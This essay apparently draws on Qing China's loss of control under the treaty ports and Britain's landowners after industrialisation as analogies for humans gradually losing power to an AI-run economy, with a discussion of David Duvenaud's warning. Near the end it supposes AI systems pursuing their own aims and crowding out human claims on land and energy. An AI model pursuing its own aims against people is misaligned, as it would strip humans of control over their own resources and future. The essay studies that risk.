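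China's share of world output fell after 1820 because other economies grew faster. Maddison puts the share at 23% in 1700, 32% in 1820, 13% in 1890 and 5% in 1952. Chinese output was a third larger in 1952 than in 1820, but world output was more than eight times as large. Annual growth rates differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

The decline in manufacturing was steeper. *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain’s Industrial Ascent* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2005) reproduces estimates by the historian Paul Bairoch in which China made about 33% of the world's manufactured goods in both 1750 and 1800, 30% in 1830, 12.5% in 1880 and 3.6% in 1913. On Bairoch's index of industrialisation per head, which Macmillan reprints and which sets Britain in 1900 at 100, China fell from 8 in 1750 to 3 in 1900. Figures for eighteenth-century crafts are rough, but errors are unlikely to account for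 a fall this large.

Economic historians still disagree about when Europe pulled ahead of China. In *The Great Divergence* (2000), Kenneth Pomeranz argued that the richest parts of China matched the richest parts of Europe until about 1800, and that Britain then pulled ahead thanks to coal and the produce of land overseas. Broadberry and colleagues date the split to the first half of the eighteenth century, and estimate that by 1750 Dutch output per head was 49% higher than in the Yangzi Delta, China's most prosperous region. Pomeranz has since moved his date to between 1700 and 1750. In *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, Broadberry, Guan and Li point out that coal and overseas land can't be the whole explanation if the gap opened that early. They suspect deeper differences in institutions.

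China had been falling behind for about a century before this led to its defeat in war. For most of that time, the Qing state was succeeding by its own standards, and its territory roughly doubled between 1680 and 1820. Officials who judged the empire by its size had little reason for alarm. People might similarly overlook relative disempowerment while they are getting richer.

### How China lost control of its own terms

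In 1840 China's total output was still about five times Britain's at comparable prices, according to Broadberry and colleagues' figures, because China had 22 times as many people. But the Qing government could use very little of it. Ma and de Jong estimate that public spending averaged only 1.7% of GDP between 1840 and 1912. At that rate, the Chinese state in 1840 would have spent the equivalent of 9% of British output to govern its much larger population.

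China's rulers also spent the money on the wrong defences. They had worried about invaders from Inner Asia and secured that frontier in great depth, but Maddison writes that they neglected the coast and had virtually no navy or modern artillery. Britain could send iron steamships up Chinese rivers.

The First Opium War grew out of the tea trade. By the 1840s British merchants were buying about 14,000 tons of Chinese tea a year, and they paid for it partly by selling opium, which China had banned. Annual opium shipments rose from 4,000 chests in 1820 to 40,000 in 1839, and silver began to flow out of China to pay for them. When a new commissioner seized and destroyed 20,000 chests that year, British traders pressed their government into war.

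The treaty that ended the war in 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong Island and opened five ports to its merchants. In Article X, the emperor agreed to publish "a fair and regular Tariff" and to limit any further duty on British goods moving inland (USC, *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*). Other countries soon obtained treaties of their own.

MIT Visualizing Cultures identifies three provisions as the core of the system that followed:

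- **Extraterritoriality** exempted foreigners from Chinese law. The United States obtained it through Article XXI of the Treaty of Wanghia, as Columbia University notes.
- **A low fixed tariff**, of about 5%, prevented China from protecting its industries against imports.
- **Most-favoured-nation clauses** gave each country any concession that another country won later, so China could not play its rivals off against each other.

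Britain and France fought China again and occupied Beijing in 1860. China then opened eleven more ports, let foreign ships use the Yangzi and legalised opium. A British official, Robert Hart, ran the customs service that collected the tariff for the Chinese government, and part of the revenue went to repay Britain and France for the cost of the war. By 1917 there were 92 treaty ports, and 19 foreign countries had acquired special rights.

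The growth gap was only one cause of Qing China's decline. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 devastated some of China's richest provinces, and the Yellow River changed course disastrously after the state stopped maintaining its dikes. Maddison also blames a conservative court that frustrated its generals' attempts to modernise. A government with more revenue and fewer rebellions might have resisted foreign powers better, even with the same output per head.

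The treaties' economic effects are also less clear than their political ones. Imported cloth hurt Chinese spinners and weavers, especially in the 1890s, and the government could not raise the tariff to help them. But modern industry also grew quickly under the treaties, much of it in the ports they had opened.

### Why Japan escaped

Japan signed similar treaties in 1858, a few years after American warships had forced it to open its ports. Japan's output per head had overtaken China's during the eighteenth century but was only about 30% of Britain's.

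Ten years later, a group of samurai overthrew the shogun's government in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within a decade the new rulers had abolished the feudal domains, introduced conscription and replaced taxes paid in rice with a land tax paid in money. They also ended the stipends of their own class. They hired foreign engineers and rewrote the law codes on European lines, partly to remove the excuse for extraterritoriality. Japanese courts gained jurisdiction over foreigners in 1899, and Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911. China did not regain control of its tariffs until about 1930, and Britain and the United States kept their extraterritorial rights there until 1943.

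Japan also defeated China in 1894–95. By Maddison's figures, China's economy in 1890 was more than five times as large as Japan's, about the same ratio as between China and Britain in 1840. A country's share of total output is therefore a poor guide to whether it can defend itself. China's share of world output also fell more after its first defeat than before it.

The Meiji government kept Japan independent by adopting the methods of the powers that threatened it, and it dismantled much of the old order to do so. A human-run sector could not easily do the same, because a school that adopted the AI-run sector's methods as thoroughly would no longer be human-run.

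### Britain's landowners after industry overtook farming

In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Most of them let it to tenant farmers, so their income depended on what farmers could earn from grain and livestock.

Farming's share of British national income fell from about a third in 1801 to a fifth in 1851 and 6% in 1901, according to estimates by the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole. Manufacturing, mining and building together overtook farming around 1820.

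Landowners dominated Parliament and used it to keep out foreign grain. The Corn Law of 1815 excluded foreign wheat until the British price reached 80 shillings a quarter (a measure of about 220 kilograms), and later versions charged a duty that fell as the price rose. Robert Peel's Conservative government repealed these laws in 1846, after the Irish potato crop failed. About two-thirds of Peel's MPs voted against him, and the party split. He won with the votes of opposition MPs, many of whom also owned land.

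Peel hoped that giving up an unpopular tariff would protect the aristocracy's wider position. The political scientist Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey argues that landowners had also invested in railways and other industries, which made them less dependent on the price of grain. Similar investments could weaken support for a protected human-run sector. A teacher who owned many AI shares would have less to lose if the law stopped reserving teaching for people.

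Repeal of the Corn Laws did landowners little harm at first. Wheat prices held up for almost 30 years because nobody could yet ship grain cheaply from the American plains. Then railways and steamships cut the cost, and wheat fell from about 57 shillings a quarter in 1872 to 23 shillings in 1894. English farm rents dropped by roughly a quarter between the late 1870s and the mid-1890s, and by around 40% in some grain-growing areas.

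France and Germany responded to cheap grain by raising tariffs. Britain did not, because most of its voters now bought bread and grew no wheat. Its landowners had given up their protection when it seemed to matter little, and they could not get it back once cheap grain arrived. A teachers' union that traded away a ban on AI teaching while the software was still poor would risk being unable to restore the ban after the software improved.

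#### Power without the economic share

Reform Acts in 1832, 1867 and 1884 extended the vote from a small minority of men to about 60% of them. The secret ballot, introduced in 1872, made it harder for landlords to punish tenants for how they voted. Even so, landowners remained a majority in the House of Commons until the 1880s, and Lord Salisbury led a government from the House of Lords until 1902.

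The decisive conflict began in 1909, when the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. After two general elections, and with the king ready to appoint hundreds of new Liberal peers, the Lords gave way and passed the Parliament Act of 1911. The act stopped them from blocking money bills and let the Commons override them on most other laws after two years. The land taxes raised very little, and the government abolished them in 1920.

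Counting from about 1820, landowners kept their tariff for roughly 25 years, their majority in the Commons for more than 60 and their veto in the Lords for about 90. Inherited seats and rural constituencies kept them in office long after they lost the tariff, but it had become too dangerous to use that office to raise the price of bread. Twentieth-century farmers, by contrast, kept their subsidies but never ran the wider economy.

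The 90 years may be a poor guide to a faster transition. Farming's income fell relative to the rest of the British economy by about 2% a year over the nineteenth century. At 10% a year, the fall from a third of national income to 6% would have taken 20 years, enough time for four or five general elections. Political institutions might then lag even further behind the economy, and might also break down sooner because the mismatch would be so obvious.

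### Duvenaud's warning and a more hopeful reading

The computer scientist David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, uses the aristocracy as a warning in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He says that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet they mostly didn't share in the giant new source of wealth that appeared. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. He makes the same point about kings, who once held absolute power and became figureheads.

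Whether landowners became poorer depends on the period and on what they owned. Rents were generally rising in the decades before the 1870s, and the historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880. After that, a family that owned only wheat farms in Essex lost much of its income. The cost of living also fell by perhaps a quarter, so the average landowner's rents bought nearly as much as before. But mortgages and family allowances were fixed sums, and heavily indebted families had to sell land to pay them.

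Owners of coal, docks or city land did far better. The Grosvenors, who owned much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, became one of the richest families in the country. Duvenaud's claim is therefore wrong for most of the nineteenth century and only partly right for the end of it. It fits better after the First World War, when much heavier taxes on income and inheritance led many families to sell their estates. He is right, more broadly, that political power and inside knowledge did not secure the aristocracy a constant share of the new wealth.

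Other people draw a hopeful lesson from the same history. Because economic growth isn't zero-sum, individual aristocrats could live as well as before even as their class lost power, and nearly everyone else gained. Hardly anyone now wants to reverse the change. By this reasoning, people could live comfortably on their property alongside far more capable AI systems, as long as the law protected them. Retired people already live on savings and pensions among younger people who could easily overpower them.

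How reassuring this is depends on who gains. Aristocrats lost power mainly to a much larger number of people who had been poorer. A similarly reassuring judgement about AI would be harder to defend if the gains went to a few owners. If they went to AI systems pursuing their own aims, the judgement would depend partly on whether those systems had interests that mattered morally.

Duvenaud says he has no conclusive argument against the possibility that people go on collecting a small rent forever. He worries mainly about a later stage, when the machine economy has doubled many times and land or energy becomes scarce. The government or other participants in the economy might then regard it as "criminally decadent" to reserve an acre for a few humans when the same resources could support millions of artificial minds.

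British politics before the First World War included a much milder version of that complaint. In 1909 David Lloyd George, the minister behind the land taxes, told a crowd that a duke cost as much to maintain as two battleships. The dukes paid more tax but kept their estates. But the voters they faced wanted pensions and cheaper food, and few needed the dukes' land for themselves.

### How closely either case fits a protected sector

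A protected sector has a legal advantage that Qing China lacked. Teachers and AI companies in the same country answer to the same courts and parliament, as British landowners and mill owners did, so a company cannot use military force to change a school's contract. Landowners kept their estates after losing their tariff because the courts still enforced property rights. But a majority was also able to legally repeal the tariff, tax the land and remove the Lords' veto.

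Qing China is a closer precedent for a country that keeps most of its work in human hands while its rivals automate. Such a country's schools might be safe from domestic AI companies but still vulnerable to foreign pressure. A law that reserves teaching for people also stops foreign firms from selling AI lessons, and a government with much stronger armed forces could demand its repeal, just as Britain demanded lower tariffs from China.

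Unlike most protected workers, landowners also owned a scarce input, and its value rose wherever industry needed sites, coal or harbours. A teacher's main asset is her skill, which could lose most of its market value outside the protected sector once AI could do the same work. The aristocracy is therefore more like the owners of land or power stations in an AI-run economy than like the staff of a guaranteed school.

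In both cases, the faster-growing side was also human. British industrialists needed workers and customers. Many industrialists also wanted what the aristocracy had, and they bought country houses, sent their sons to the same schools and accepted peerages. Aristocratic families married into business fortunes, including American ones. Winston Churchill, for example, was the grandson of both a duke and a New York financier. The foreign powers in China wanted Chinese tea and Chinese buyers, which gave them a reason to trade with the country as well as to coerce it. People could also learn the foreign powers' technology, and Japan learned enough to defeat China within 30 years of the Meiji Restoration.

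An AI-run sector might not need human workers or customers, and it would not need country houses. Teachers and nurses with savings could still buy shares in it, but they could not enter it through training or marriage.
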